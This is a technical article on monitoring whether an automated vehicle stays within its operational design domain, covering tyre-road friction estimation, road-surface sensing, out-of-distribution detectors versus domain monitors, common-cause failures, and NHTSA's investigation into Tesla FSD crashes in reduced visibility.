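One road offers three times as much grip as the other, but at 0.5% slip the forces differ by only 28 N. A tyre on the road with more grip would produce the same 357 N as on the other road if it were 8% less stiff, and stiffness varies by more than that in ordinary use. Svendenius cites a test in which it fell by 20% between the first and fifth braking as the tyre warmed up. A worn tread is stiffer than a new one. In another test, lower pressure made three of five tyres stiffer but had almost the opposite effect on the other two, so the monitor can't apply a standard correction for pressure.

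Errors in measuring slip are just as troublesome. Gustafsson (1996), in *Slip-Based Tire-Road Friction Estimation*, found that a 0.2 bar pressure change in one tyre could shift the measured slip by 0.1 percentage points by changing the wheel's radius. For the tyre in the table, that shift corresponds to 80 N, nearly three times the gap.

At 2% slip, the gap is 381 N, and the stiffness would have to be 31% lower to explain it. But at that slip, the tyre on the slippery road has only 206 N of braking force left, so the monitor can detect the low grip with some confidence only after the car has used most of it.

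### Estimating grip from the bend in the curve

The monitor can reduce its dependence on stiffness by comparing forces at different slips. Between 0.5% and 2% slip, the force grows 3.6-fold if μ is 0.9 but only 2.8-fold if μ is 0.3. Svendenius's estimator uses this difference to fit the stiffness C and μ together. It first sorts measurements into bins of slip and force so that hours of gentle driving don't outweigh a few seconds of harder braking.

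Svendenius tested how much of the curve the method needs by gradually braking an extra wheel on a truck until it locked. The wheel had to use 69–75% of the available grip on dry asphalt, 74–95% on wet asphalt and 66–81% on snow before the method could estimate μ to within 0.15. On ice, winter and summer tyres had to reach the limit of grip. Fichtinger and colleagues cite a later study in which the requirement was about 60%.

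On dry asphalt, where Svendenius measured a μ of about 1.2, using 69% of the available grip means braking at over 0.8 g, an emergency stop. On snow, a winter tyre reaches that share at only about 0.26 g. The method therefore works best on slippery roads, where knowing the grip matters most but the car also has the least to spare.

Trials in a Volvo S40 followed this pattern. As the car accelerated on snow, the estimate settled to within 0.2 of the true value when the tyres were using about half the available grip. On asphalt, the curve didn't bend enough to measure, so the estimator mostly returned the highest value its settings allowed. A disturbance in the data also made it wrongly report low grip for about 0.7 seconds.

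*Mapping Tire-Road Friction Coefficients Along Driven Trajectories* (Ojala, 2026) compares eight versions of two common types of estimator in a simulation with hard acceleration, braking and steering. Their average errors in the friction coefficient, μ, ranged from 0.10 to 0.29. The better ones stopped updating μ when slip was too small to be informative.

The other four also greatly overstated their certainty. The true μ should lie within one standard deviation of the estimate about 68% of the time, but did so only 8–38% of the time. This is a serious fault in a domain monitor, because a narrow interval around a wrong value can hide an exit from the ODD. Gentler driving would probably make the errors larger.

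Ojala's own method had an average error of 0.05, but it processes the recording after the drive, so it can't warn the car that made the recording. It is meant for mapping grip for other vehicles.

### Does the initial slope depend on the road?

Gustafsson's slip-slope method avoids hard braking by using the initial part of the curve, although the brush model predicts that this part does not depend on the available grip. The method estimates the initial slope k, the grip in use per unit of slip, which corresponds to C/N. The software compares the speeds of driven and undriven wheels, calculates the driving force from the engine torque, and continuously fits the slope and the slip offset together. It also checks for a run of prediction errors in the same direction, so that it can update the estimate quickly when the surface changes.

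Gustafsson's road tests support a link between this slope and available grip, though he acknowledges that such a link contradicts classical tyre theory. With one winter tyre, a threshold of k = 30 separated asphalt from snow and ice. On a major road covered with invisible ice, the prototype, which used only a production car's ordinary sensors, raised an alarm and correctly estimated the grip at about 0.4.

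Svendenius also found that slope and grip tend to vary together, but his measurements show how unreliable the relationship is:

| Surface | Winter tyre: slope | Winter tyre: μ | Summer tyre: slope | Summer tyre: μ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry asphalt | 25 | 1.2 | 37 | 1.2 |
| Wet asphalt | 28 | 1.0 | 43 | 1.1 |
| Wet basalt | 16 | 0.27 | – | – |
| Snow | 14 | 0.40 | 23 | 0.26 |
| Ice | 6 | 0.08 | 4 | 0.08 |

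The summer tyre on snow has almost the same slope as the winter tyre on dry asphalt, but less than a quarter of the grip. Even with the winter tyre alone, the slope is steeper on wet basalt than on snow, although wet basalt is more slippery. Svendenius adds that very rough asphalt can combine high grip with a low slope because less of the tread touches it.

Müller, Uchanski and Hedrick (2003), in *Estimation of the Maximum Tire-Road Friction Coefficient*, support the link between slope and μ, but their software misclassified 20% of cases when it only had to distinguish a dry road from a lubricated one. The lubricated road had a μ of about 0.6 and braking peaked at 3.9 m/s², or about 0.4 g, so the car was already using two-thirds of its grip. *Maximum Tire-Road Friction Coefficient Estimation* notes that converting a slope into μ requires prior knowledge, such as a look-up table, and reports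 very high variance between the two. Ojala cites track tests by Andrieux, Vandanjon and colleagues (2010) as evidence that slope and μ may not correlate across different surfaces.

The slope seems to depend on the road, perhaps because of what happens in the thin layer between rubber and surface, or because snow gives way. But too many other things affect it to determine μ from the slope alone. A sudden fall in the slope is better evidence, since tyres don't wear out or change type within a second.

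Gustafsson's classifier calibrates itself on asphalt, then classifies a road as slippery when the slope falls below 90% of the asphalt reference and as very slippery when it falls below 70%. The slope was repeatable only to about 10%, so a typical error could bring a normal reading down to about the slippery threshold. Losing 0.5 bar from a driven tyre lowered the slope by 20%, enough to make dry asphalt look slippery unless the car detected the pressure loss.

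The method needs less force than fitting the bend, but the force has to vary. To keep the bias in the slope below 10%, Gustafsson requires the grip in use to have a standard deviation of at least 0.025. On one road on one day, the estimated slope was 84 when the driving force varied well and 148 when it hardly varied. His original version also didn't work during braking, in sharp turns or for the first 10 kilometres with cold tyres, so a vehicle setting off on an icy morning would have no calibrated estimate at first.

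### Steering torque, vibration and sound

In a bend, the bristles deflect sideways, most of all towards the back of the contact patch. The cornering force therefore acts behind the patch's centre and produces a torque that tends to straighten the wheel. As the back begins to slide, the force moves forwards and this torque weakens. In the simple brush model, when a tyre uses 30% of its grip, the cornering force is 11% below a linear extrapolation of its initial slope, but its distance behind the centre has shrunk by 21%, so the torque gives an earlier sign of low grip than the force does.

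This method works only while the car is cornering, and the simple model predicts steering torque less accurately than braking force. Svendenius describes an estimator by Pasterkamp and Pacejka that uses a neural network to compensate for this lower accuracy.

Other methods use the texture of the road. Small bumps make a wheel's speed fluctuate, and the wheel's resonant frequency indicates the tyre's stiffness. According to Svendenius, this can reveal a change of surface but not the value of μ. Gustafsson uses the size of the fluctuations to recognise gravel, where the slip slope can take almost any value. A microphone near the tyre also picks up information about friction, but it is hard to separate from other noise.

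*Binary Road Surface Classification Using Machine Learning on Production Vehicle Signals* (2026) sorts roads into only two classes, using signals available during cruising. This could be enough for a domain monitor, provided the boundary between the classes is close to the ODD limit.

### Testing the road on purpose

If normal driving doesn't load the tyres enough, the vehicle can load them deliberately, most simply with a short brake pulse. Braking at 0.3 g for half a second shows that the tyres can supply a grip of about 0.3, but it also slows the car by 5 km/h. Repeating this every few seconds would annoy the passengers and could surprise the driver behind.

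An electric car with a motor on each axle can avoid the change in speed by driving one axle harder while the other drives less or brakes. Fichtinger and colleagues vary this split in an eight-second cycle and compare the speeds of the two axles. In their simulation, shorter cycles delayed detection of a change in surface because the extra force didn't last long enough to trigger the detector. Detection was faster when the split switched abruptly than when it varied in a smooth wave.

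In road tests during acceleration, a wave of about 500 N per axle was enough for the software to detect changes between dry asphalt and a snow-covered frozen lake, which it couldn't do reliably with the normal even split. The wave added less than 0.05 to the grip in use. A skilled co-driver felt no change in the car's behaviour on a straight road, though cycles shorter than four seconds were audible. However, the test detects a change in the slip slope, which is an ambiguous sign of how much grip is available.

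Checking whether μ is at least 0.4 would take much more force. In a car with 4,000 N on each tyre, one axle would have to drive with 3,200 N while the other braked with the same force. At 100 km/h, this would take 89 kW on top of the power the car needs to keep moving. Regenerative braking can recover some of this energy, but the rest is lost as heat.

The larger problem is safety, because the vehicle has to choose the size of the test before it knows how much grip there is. On ice with a μ of 0.1, each axle can transmit only 800 N, so the same test would spin one pair of wheels and could lock the other. Fichtinger and colleagues keep their forces small for this reason. They also mention a method that measures friction on public roads by braking a single wheel to its limit while an expert driver keeps the car on course. An ADS would have to do the driver's job without knowing in advance how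 the car will react. A vehicle could start with a weak pulse and increase it only while the wheels show no unusual slip, but the road may change in the time this takes.

### Looking at the road ahead

All these methods measure the road under the tyres. Cameras and near-infrared sensors can examine the road ahead, but they detect only what the surface looks like, so the monitor has to infer a range of μ from the type of surface.

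A near-infrared sensor shines light at the road and compares how much comes back at different wavelengths. Water and ice absorb some of these wavelengths to different degrees, so the sensor can distinguish surfaces that look alike in an ordinary camera image. Gustafsson notes that early optical sensors at the front of the car can detect an icy spot slightly before the tyres reach it, but are hard to keep clean. If the sensor points at the road five metres ahead, a car at 100 km/h has only 0.18 seconds before it reaches that spot.

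A camera covers more distance, but in little detail. With the camera from the fog example, an icy patch 10 metres long takes up six or seven rows of pixels at 50 metres and fewer than two at 100 metres.

Most camera software sorts the road into classes such as dry, wet and snowy. In *ODD monitoring in Autonomous Vehicles*, Subramanian and Büker list the lack of methods that estimate friction directly as one of the field's main problems. The few available datasets also contain many more examples of some surfaces than of others. *Road Grip Uncertainty Estimation Through Surface State Segmentation* (2025) uses the classified surface to estimate how uncertain the grip is.

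*Road Surface Condition Detection with Machine Learning* (2025) uses weather data and about 22,000 hand-labelled images from roadside cameras in New York State. Even with fixed cameras and weather data to help, accuracy is only 81.5% on cameras that were new to the software. Two of the six classes, "poor visibility" and "obstructed", are useful for a monitor because they let the software report that it can't judge the surface. The other four are dry, wet, snow and severe snow, so there is no correct label for an icy road without snow.

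Black ice is hard for any camera to detect. It is thin and clear, so the asphalt shows through and the road can look wet or even dry. Near-infrared light helps with bare ice, but water on top of the ice absorbs some of the same light and can hide it. This makes melting ice, which is especially slippery, harder to recognise.

Thin films of water cause a different problem, because a correct "wet" label still leaves the friction coefficient, μ, uncertain. In Svendenius's tests, wet asphalt had a μ of at least 1.0, while wet basalt on a track built to be slippery had only 0.27. Friction also depends on water depth and speed. Svendenius cites measurements with 3 millimetres of water on the road, in which the friction of a locked wheel fell from 0.7 near standstill to about 0.05 at 100 km/h. A camera would have to distinguish a damp road from one under a few millimetres of water, often at a shallow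 angle and in reflected light.

### What a monitor can assert about grip

The grip in use cannot exceed the available grip, so every force the tyres transmit sets a lower bound on μ. *Online Slip Detection and Friction Coefficient Estimation for Autonomous Racing* (2025) uses the highest grip reached without slipping as its estimate of μ. This makes sense on a racetrack, where cars regularly approach the limit. Gustafsson puts the grip in use during normal driving below 0.2, so on public roads the highest grip reached is still a valid lower bound but a poor estimate of μ.

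Bends provide evidence of grip without a separate test. A car taking a bend with a 200-metre radius at 80 km/h uses a grip of about 0.25. If its ODD requires 0.2, the monitor can confirm that this stretch of road had enough grip. If the ODD requires 0.4, the monitor cannot tell, because the car could have taken the bend at that speed with an available grip of either 0.3 or 0.9.

The bound also has to be specific to each tyre. The racing method adds up the forces on the whole car, so its result is an average across the four tyres. If a car brakes at 0.3 g with its left wheels on ice and its right wheels on asphalt, the left tyres may supply 0.1 and the right tyres 0.5. A monitor using the average would report an available grip of 0.3, even though the left tyres had only 0.1.

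Lower bounds go out of date quickly. Hard braking on dry asphalt provides no evidence about a shaded bridge 500 metres further on, so the monitor should discard the bound after a short distance, and immediately if the slip slope drops or the surface looks different. When a wheel begins to spin or lock, the force is close to μN, which gives the monitor a good estimate of μ, but by then the car is already on the slippery road.

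For the road ahead, the monitor can only estimate a range of grip from the surface class and temperature. In Svendenius's tests, μ on snow was between 0.26 and 0.51, depending on the tyre. If the camera detects snow and the car has just used a grip of 0.3 on the same surface, the range for that stretch narrows to 0.3–0.51. Grip in this range meets an ODD minimum of 0.25 but may fall short of a minimum of 0.4.

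Temperature matters most when the road looks wet. At 15 °C, the monitor can rule out ice and only has to estimate the grip of the wet surface. At 0 °C, the same image could show wet asphalt with a μ of 1.0 or ice with a μ of 0.08. That interval includes almost any grip limit a developer might choose, so the monitor has to report that grip is unknown. If the developer has instead replaced the grip limit with a ban on wet roads at 4 °C or lower, the monitor can use the same image and temperature to determine whether the vehicle meets that condition of its operational design domain.

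## Unfamiliar inputs versus conditions outside the domain

The methods described so far each measure one condition, such as visibility or grip. A monitor could instead check whether the current sensor data resemble the driving software's training data. If a camera image is unlike anything in the training data, the software may handle it badly. Machine-learning researchers call such an image an out-of-distribution input and have built many detectors for inputs of this kind.

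The abbreviation for "out-of-distribution", OOD, is easily confused with ODD, and the two ideas are often confused too. *Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection Performance on Autonomous Driving Datasets* (2024) describes the typical automotive approach as adding a supervisor that detects anomalies, which may indicate that the vehicle is leaving its ODD. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025) go further and include recognising when a system has left its ODD among the tasks of out-of-distribution detection.

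Whether an input is out-of-distribution depends on the training data, but whether the vehicle has left its ODD depends on the driving conditions and the specification. Suppose an ODD excludes heavy snow, and the developer retrains the software on 50,000 images of it. Heavy snow is then familiar to the software but still outside the ODD. If the developer had instead deleted the snow limit from the specification, heavy snow would be within the ODD without being any more familiar to the software.

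### The four combinations

| | Familiar from training | Unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|
| **Permitted by the ODD** | Ordinary traffic on a dry motorway | A carnival float on a trailer, in clear weather |
| **Forbidden by the ODD** | Heavy snow that happens to be in the training set | A dust storm that the developers never recorded |

On the dry motorway, a domain monitor and a distribution detector should both stay silent.

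The carnival float is strange, but few ODDs restrict the shape of other vehicles, so the car is still inside its domain and an ODD exit reported here would be false. A warning that the input is unfamiliar is still useful, because the car might fail to recognise the float. Hodge and colleagues give the example of a rare traffic sign that appears in only a few training images. The sign is inside the ODD, but the sign detector may not have learned to recognise it.

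Heavy snow is the dangerous case because the training data includes it, so a distribution detector does not flag it. Developers have good reasons to train on conditions outside the ODD. For example, a vehicle caught in snow has to perceive the road well enough to complete its fallback. Such data can also get into the training set unnoticed, as happened with the aviation dataset discussed below, in which over a third of the training images were outside the ODD.

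Location limits cause the same problem. *Towards Rigorous Design of OoD Detectors* (Cheng, Wu and colleagues, 2023) points out that if a system is allowed to drive only in Munich, a standard learned detector is unlikely to distinguish images of Munich from images of other German cities. A map and a satellite position would immediately show whether the vehicle is in Munich.

In the dust storm, the distribution detector gives a useful warning. But it would give the same warning about the carnival float, so the warning alone doesn't show whether the car has to stop.

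### A good detector that misses most exits

The counts in this table are invented. They describe 1,000 drives by a vehicle with a very good distribution detector.

| Kind of drive | Drives | Flagged as unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted and familiar | 880 | 9 |
| Permitted but unfamiliar | 40 | 38 |
| Forbidden but familiar | 60 | 1 |
| Forbidden and unfamiliar | 20 | 19 |

The detector flags 57 of the 60 unfamiliar drives, or 95%, and 10 of the 940 familiar ones, or about 1%. But the vehicle leaves its ODD on 80 drives, and the detector flags only 20 of them. It would miss 75% of exits and raise 47 false alarms if used as a domain monitor.

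Improving the detector wouldn't help. If u is the share of exits that look unfamiliar, d the share of unfamiliar drives that the detector flags and f the share of familiar drives that it flags by mistake, then

share of exits caught = ud + (1 − u)f.

A perfect detector has d = 1 and f = 0, so it catches a share u of the exits. In this example u is 20/80, so even a perfect detector misses 75% of the exits.

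### Whether the output is wrong

A third question is whether the software's output is wrong on the current input. A car can miss a pedestrian on an ordinary sunny street, or detect every pedestrian correctly in forbidden snow. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022), the set of inputs on which a model is correct is called its scope:

model scope = {x : f(x) = Ω(x)},

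where f(x) is the model's output and Ω(x) the true answer. Guérin and colleagues argue that researchers should judge runtime monitors by how well they reject inputs outside this scope, since the purpose of a monitor is to stop wrong outputs. In their view, unfamiliarity is only a proxy for error, and not a very good one.

Researchers who tested an image classifier argue that nobody can say exactly where "unfamiliar" begins. As they brightened a set of test images in three steps, the classifier's accuracy fell from 93.7% to 80.4%, then 55.2%, then 37.9%. The first step clearly changed the images, yet the classifier was still right about four times out of five. Researchers therefore have to choose where to draw the line between familiar and unfamiliar images, whereas anyone with the correct labels can count the classifier's errors.

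They also argue that even a perfect out-of-distribution detector would reject some correct outputs and accept some wrong ones. They tested this in 54 scenarios, which combined three image datasets and two types of neural network with new classes of object, altered images and deliberate attacks. They simulated a perfect detector by using known labels to identify the out-of-distribution images. When those images showed new classes of object, the detector caught a median of less than 93% of errors. It did worse on altered images and attacks.

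Even 93% is probably too high for a vehicle on the road. A classifier with 93.7% accuracy makes 630 errors on 10,000 familiar images. If the test also includes 10,000 images of new classes, all of which the classifier gets wrong, the perfect detector catches 10,000 of 10,630 errors, or 94%. With only 100 images of new classes, it catches 100 of 730, or 14%. Objects from new classes are rare on most roads, so a vehicle's mix of inputs may be closer to the second case.

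Guérin and colleagues also compared six monitors and found that the best at recognising unfamiliar images were not always the best at catching errors. Their experiments used small pictures of objects and house numbers, so the percentages don't apply to driving, but the argument doesn't depend on them. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024) uses the same standard, judging a monitor by whether it rejects wrong predictions and accepts right ones.

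Many supposed distribution detectors don't measure unfamiliarity very well either. They use the internal values or the confidence of a network that developers trained for another task. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained a network to distinguish aeroplanes, cats and trucks, which didn't require it to learn what separates dogs from cats. They then tested whether its internal values would reveal that images of dogs were new. The score ranked a dog as more unusual than a familiar image only 53.7% of the time, when chance alone would give 50%.

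Developers want a car detector to find cars equally well in light and heavy snow, so training tends to make it ignore the snow. The better this works, the less useful the detector's internal values may be for measuring how hard it is snowing.

A domain monitor must do more than catch wrong outputs, because a vehicle outside its ODD may still perceive everything correctly even though its safety case no longer covers it. A monitor that reacts only when perception fails may also react too late for a handover. The vehicle therefore needs to check both whether its perception is working and whether it is within its ODD.

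*A Method for the Runtime Validation of AI-based Environment Perception* (Aslam, Buragohain and colleagues, 2024) applies a similar division to driving. A situation monitor checks whether the car is in circumstances its developers considered, and a function monitor checks whether camera and lidar software detect the same objects in a safety zone around the car. They tested only the function monitor, qualitatively, with a model car in a laboratory.

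### All three monitors in an aircraft landing system

An aviation study tests all three kinds of monitor together. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, separate them by the threat they address and the data they may use:

- A domain monitor checks written rules about operating conditions, often with data from extra sensors.
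- A distribution monitor looks for inputs that are inside the ODD but unlike the training data. It may use only the inputs and data about them.
- A model-scope monitor looks for signs of error in the network's internal values or outputs.

By this definition, most published "out-of-distribution" detectors are model-scope monitors. An odd internal value doesn't show that the image is unfamiliar, because the network may have misread an ordinary image.

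The network in the study finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. Its ODD requires a runway with distinctive markings, fully visible, in clear daylight without fog or rain. The aircraft must also be within an approach cone, between 0.08 and 3 nautical miles from the runway and within set limits on its path and tilt. Of the 12,212 synthetic training images, 7,868 (64%) met the cone limits. Dario and colleagues removed the rest, then used 6,410 for training and 1,458 for validation.

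They built a simple version of each monitor:

1. The domain monitor checks the aircraft's position and tilt against the cone. It can't check the weather, because the dataset has no weather information.
2. The distribution monitor measures the image's brightness, saturation, entropy (roughly, how varied the pixels are) and amount of edges. It rejects the image if any of these is extreme compared with the training images. This design follows Torens, Jünger and colleagues (2025), in *Runtime monitoring of operational design domain to safeguard machine learning components*.
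3. The model-scope monitor records the values in the network's last layer before the output when it detects training runways correctly, and draws boxes around clusters of these values. It rejects detections that fall outside the boxes.

The test used 2,212 synthetic images of 79 other runways. An output counted as wrong if the network missed the runway or drew a box that didn't match it closely. The table gives results per 1,000 images, and its last column is calculated from the others.

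| Monitors in use | Wrong outputs rejected | Wrong outputs accepted | Correct outputs rejected | Wrong share of accepted outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 202 | 0 | 20.2% |
| Domain | 46 | 156 | 159 | 19.6% |
| Distribution | 41 | 161 | 150 | 19.9% |
| Model scope | 40 | 162 | 66 | 18.1% |
| Domain + distribution | 74 | 127 | 275 | 19.5% |
| Domain + model scope | 74 | 127 | 203 | 17.6% |
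| Distribution + model scope | 71 | 131 | 202 | 18.0% |
| All three | 97 | 105 | 311 | 17.7% |

Dario and colleagues emphasise that the monitors complement one another. Together, the monitors catch about half the errors, more than twice as many as any one alone, but they do so by rejecting 408 of every 1,000 images. Rejecting that many at random would have caught about 82 errors, compared with 97 for the monitors. The remaining outputs are only slightly more reliable than the full set. Only the model-scope monitor is clearly better than chance on its own, rejecting 11% of the images and catching 20% of the errors. Dario and colleagues conclude that the monitors reject too many correct outputs for safety-critical use.

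However, these measures penalize the domain monitor for working as intended. The 159 correct outputs it rejected came from images outside the approach cone, which it is designed to reject. The network was wrong on 22% of the images outside the cone and nearly 20% of those inside, so being inside the ODD was a poor guide to whether the output was correct.

A second experiment added blur, noise, excess brightness and artificial fog to the test images. These changes did not affect the position data, so the domain monitor could not detect them, and Dario and colleagues tested only the other two monitors. The fog results are the most relevant because the written ODD forbids fog.

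| Added fog | Wrong outputs without a monitor | Images rejected by the distribution monitor | Images rejected by the model-scope monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light | 24.2% | 40.0% | 12.6% |
| Medium | 26.1% | 78.6% | 14.3% |
| Heavy | 29.3% | 94.7% | 17.0% |

The distribution monitor can usefully replace a fog sensor in heavy fog, but it accepts 60% of the light-fog images, which are all outside the written ODD. The model-scope monitor accepts most images even in heavy fog, since the network still detects most runways.

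Other changes produced the opposite problem. The distribution monitor rejected 99.8% of images with even a little random noise, which is more likely to come from a faulty camera than from the weather. It rejected 19.4% of images with medium frosted blur, almost the same as for clean images, although the network's error rate had nearly doubled to 38.6%. It rejected many more, 71.7%, only when the blur was heavy.

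### Weather classifiers can be unfamiliar with the weather

Instead of using distribution scores, a developer might train a classifier to identify the weather. This checks an operating condition directly, but the classifier is also a learned component and may encounter weather unlike its training data.

*Style-Based Neural Architectures for Real-Time Weather Classification* (2026) trains networks on internet images to recognise sun, fog, rain and snow. The best network scores 98.8% on test images from the same collection and between 79% and 94% on four other datasets. These are F1 scores, which combine the share of cases found with the share of reports that are correct. The network mistakes white gravel for snow, which could cause a vehicle to report wrongly that it has left its ODD. It also fails when rain and fog occur together, because it can output only one class. If an ODD permits rain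 but not fog, an output of "rain" would hide the fact that the vehicle had left the ODD. In a dust storm, the network would still have to output sun, fog, rain or snow.

Street-level images of fog, rain and sand are scarce, so Maghsoumi, Atia and Fallah (2026), in *Weather-Aware Domain Adaptation for Street-View Weather Recognition*, train a network on labelled images from other sources and adapt it using unlabelled street images. They report better accuracy on street images, but they decide when to stop training by checking accuracy on labelled street images, which a developer facing new weather wouldn't have. The method also trains the network to give confident answers on the unlabelled images, which could make its mistakes harder to recognise.

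A detector for weather that the classifier doesn't know has the same problem as the classifier, because it also needs an ODD. Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, leave learned distribution detectors out of their method partly because each one "would itself require another ODD". *Tailored Uncertainty Estimation for Deep Learning Systems* (2022) similarly gives an uncertainty estimator its own ODD, which in the paper's example is larger than the ODD of the model being checked.

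A weather classifier also needs this larger domain. If the vehicle may drive in light snow but not heavy snow, the classifier has to work in both, so its developers should train it on plenty of heavy snow. However, a distribution detector trained on the same data would not flag these forbidden conditions as unfamiliar. The chain of monitors can end with a simpler device, such as a thermometer, whose working range the developer can test directly.

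### What a distribution score can add

The best reason to keep a distribution score is that people overlook conditions when they write an ODD. If nobody thought of falling ash from a wildfire, Shakeri's permissive rule lets the vehicle drive in it, and a monitor that checks the written ODD will report no violation. A distribution detector may flag the ash even though the ODD doesn't mention it.

Of the 1,000 drives, any that involved a forgotten hazard would be among the 40 permitted but unfamiliar ones, because the written ODD doesn't exclude that hazard. Some of the 38 flags counted as false exits could therefore be the detector's most useful warnings. The developer should review the recordings of those drives and decide for each one whether the ODD needs a new limit or the software needs more training.

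Christensen and colleagues propose building the ODD itself from recorded conditions. Each recorded point gives a new condition an affinity between 0 and 1, which is higher the closer the two are. The method combines the affinities as

α = 1 − (1 − α₁)(1 − α₂)…(1 − αₙ),

so two points with affinities of 0.5 and 0.4 give a total of 0.7. The condition is inside the ODD if the total reaches a set threshold, and known forbidden samples must stay below it. This can capture combinations of conditions that an expert would struggle to write down. But it may also exclude safe conditions that nobody recorded, and the vehicle still has to measure its current conditions before it can compare them with the recorded ones.

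Developers can also improve a distribution detector by choosing its reference data carefully. Cheng and colleagues require everything the detector accepts as familiar to lie inside the specified domain. One way to work towards this is to fit the detector only to images of permitted conditions, while still training the driving software on snow. If the detector in the invented example then flagged 95% of the snowy drives too, it would catch 76 of the 80 exits instead of 20.

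That would work only for conditions that change the image, so it would not help with the Munich limit or with ice that looks like a wet road. Cheng and colleagues suggest testing such detectors on data from cars that first use the same sensors for driver assistance. Owners drive these cars in all reasonable conditions, so the recordings should include many conditions outside the later automated system's domain.

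A monitor that uses the score to help estimate whether the vehicle is inside its domain should give much more weight to an unfamiliar result than to a familiar one. Of the 1,000 drives, 8% include an exit from the domain. With the original detector, that share is 30% among the 67 flagged drives and 6.4% among the 933 unflagged ones, so a familiar image is very weak evidence that the vehicle is still inside its domain.

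## When the domain monitor and the driving perception fail together

A car that fails to detect dense fog may still detect the vehicle ahead and brake for it. A crash is much more likely if its driving perception also misses the vehicle. A domain monitor's miss rate therefore matters most when perception is failing, and the rate at those moments can be far higher than the monitor's average.

Let bad conditions be those that the ODD forbids because they degrade perception. Then:

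P(perception fails and monitor misses | bad conditions) = P(perception fails | bad conditions) × P(monitor misses | perception fails, bad conditions)

Suppose a vehicle spends 1% of its driving time in bad conditions, and its perception fails for 10% of that time. In the developer's tests, the monitor missed 1% of bad conditions overall, but 30% of those in which perception had failed. Both components then fail together for 0.01 × 0.10 × 0.30, or 0.03%, of the driving time. A developer who assumed that the failures were independent would use the overall miss rate and get 0.001%. For a taxi that drives 3,000 hours a year, the two would fail together for 54 minutes a year, when the developer expected less than two.

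The monitor's average miss rate in this example also understates its miss rate on the road. If perception had failed in more than one in thirty of the test recordings, the monitor's misses in those recordings alone would have pushed its average above 1%. On the road, perception fails in one in ten bad conditions, so the test recordings must have been easier than the conditions on the road.

### The beta-factor model

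Nuclear engineers faced the same problem with backup equipment. If each of two pumps fails to start once in a hundred attempts, independent failures would disable both once in 10,000. But a flood or a bad maintenance procedure can disable both at once, which engineers call a common-cause failure. The beta-factor model, which dates from the 1970s, assumes that a share β of each component's failures comes from causes that disable all of them. If each component fails with probability q,

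P(both fail) = βq + ((1 − β)q)²

With β at 10%, both pumps fail about 11 times in 10,000. A third pump would lower this only to 10, because the flood disables that one as well. IEC 61508, a general standard for safety-related electronics, includes a scoring method for estimating β. For sensors, the method gives values between 1% and 10%.

The model describes identical components, but it adapts easily to a monitor. Let β be the share of perception failures whose cause also defeats the monitor, and m the monitor's miss rate for all other reasons:

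P(monitor misses | perception fails) = β + (1 − β)m

If m is 1%, the 30% in the example implies a β of about 29%. Halving m would reduce the 30% only to 29.6%. To do better, a developer has to find out what the two components share.

### Why separate development isn't enough

Giving the monitor and the perception software to different teams removes some shared causes of failure, but people who work separately can still have trouble with the same cases. Knight and Leveson (1986) tested this in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*. Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs to one specification without consulting one another, and the researchers ran every program on a million random test cases. At least two programs failed on 1,255 of the cases, roughly ten times as many as independent failures would produce.

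Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual Modeling of Coincident Failures in Multiversion Software*, give the mathematics for programs that teams develop by different methods. Applied to a vehicle, let a be the probability that perception fails in a given situation, and b the probability that the monitor misses it. Even if the two fail independently within each situation, across all situations

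P(both fail) = mean(a) × mean(b) + cov(a, b).

The covariance is positive when the same situations are hard for both the monitor and the driving perception, and negative when situations that are hard for one are easy for the other. In the invented figures below, monitor A infers visibility from how far away the camera still detects cars, so it can mistake very dense fog for an empty road. Monitor B measures the laser light that the fog reflects, which is stronger in denser fog.

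| | Share of cases | Perception fails | Monitor A misses | Monitor B misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate fog | 90% | 5% | 1% | 5.5% |
| Very dense fog | 10% | 55% | 41% | 0.5% |
| Average | | 10% | 5% | 5% |
| Fails together with perception | | | 2.3% | 0.28% |

The two monitors have the same average miss rate, and each would fail together with perception 0.5% of the time if their failures were independent of perception's. Monitor A's joint failure rate is almost five times that, and monitor B's is about half. A domain monitor can therefore have a lower joint failure rate than independence would give if it measures what makes perception fail.

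Like monitor A, a learned monitor can easily fail at the same time as the driving perception. If both use the same camera, glare from a low sun can hide the car ahead and also overexpose the pixels that the monitor needs. If they also share the early layers of a neural network, those layers may discard signs of snow because a car detector learns to ignore them, which leaves the monitor without the evidence it needs.

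Separate networks avoid the second problem, but their training data may still have the same gaps. Dust storms are rare, so two teams that collect recordings independently may both miss them. Labels can also cause the monitor and the driving software to fail together. If developers train the monitor to recognise moments when the driving software had low confidence, it won't learn to recognise moments when the software was confident but wrong.

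### Nine crashes and an alleged defect

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, is a driver assistance system. It steers, accelerates and brakes, but a person has to supervise it and take over when necessary. Its "degradation detection system" is meant to detect when camera visibility is too poor and warn the driver. This is part of what a domain monitor does in an ADS.

NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation of FSD, PE24031, on 17 October 2024. The opening summary, *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024), lists four crashes that happened after a Tesla with FSD engaged entered an area of sun glare, fog or airborne dust. In one, the car killed a pedestrian. The evaluation covered about 2.4 million vehicles, and NHTSA at first described the alleged problem broadly, saying that FSD's engineering controls might not react properly to reduced visibility. NHTSA sent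 Tesla its first set of questions, *Information Request ID PE24031-01* (2024), in November.

On 18 March 2026 NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, EA26002. The agency must take this step before it can seek a recall, according to a Reuters report in Malay Mail. The summary that closed the first stage, NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), counts nine crashes, one of them fatal, and describes a narrower defect. When visibility falls, the degradation detection system allegedly fails to detect the degraded state and to warn the driver appropriately.

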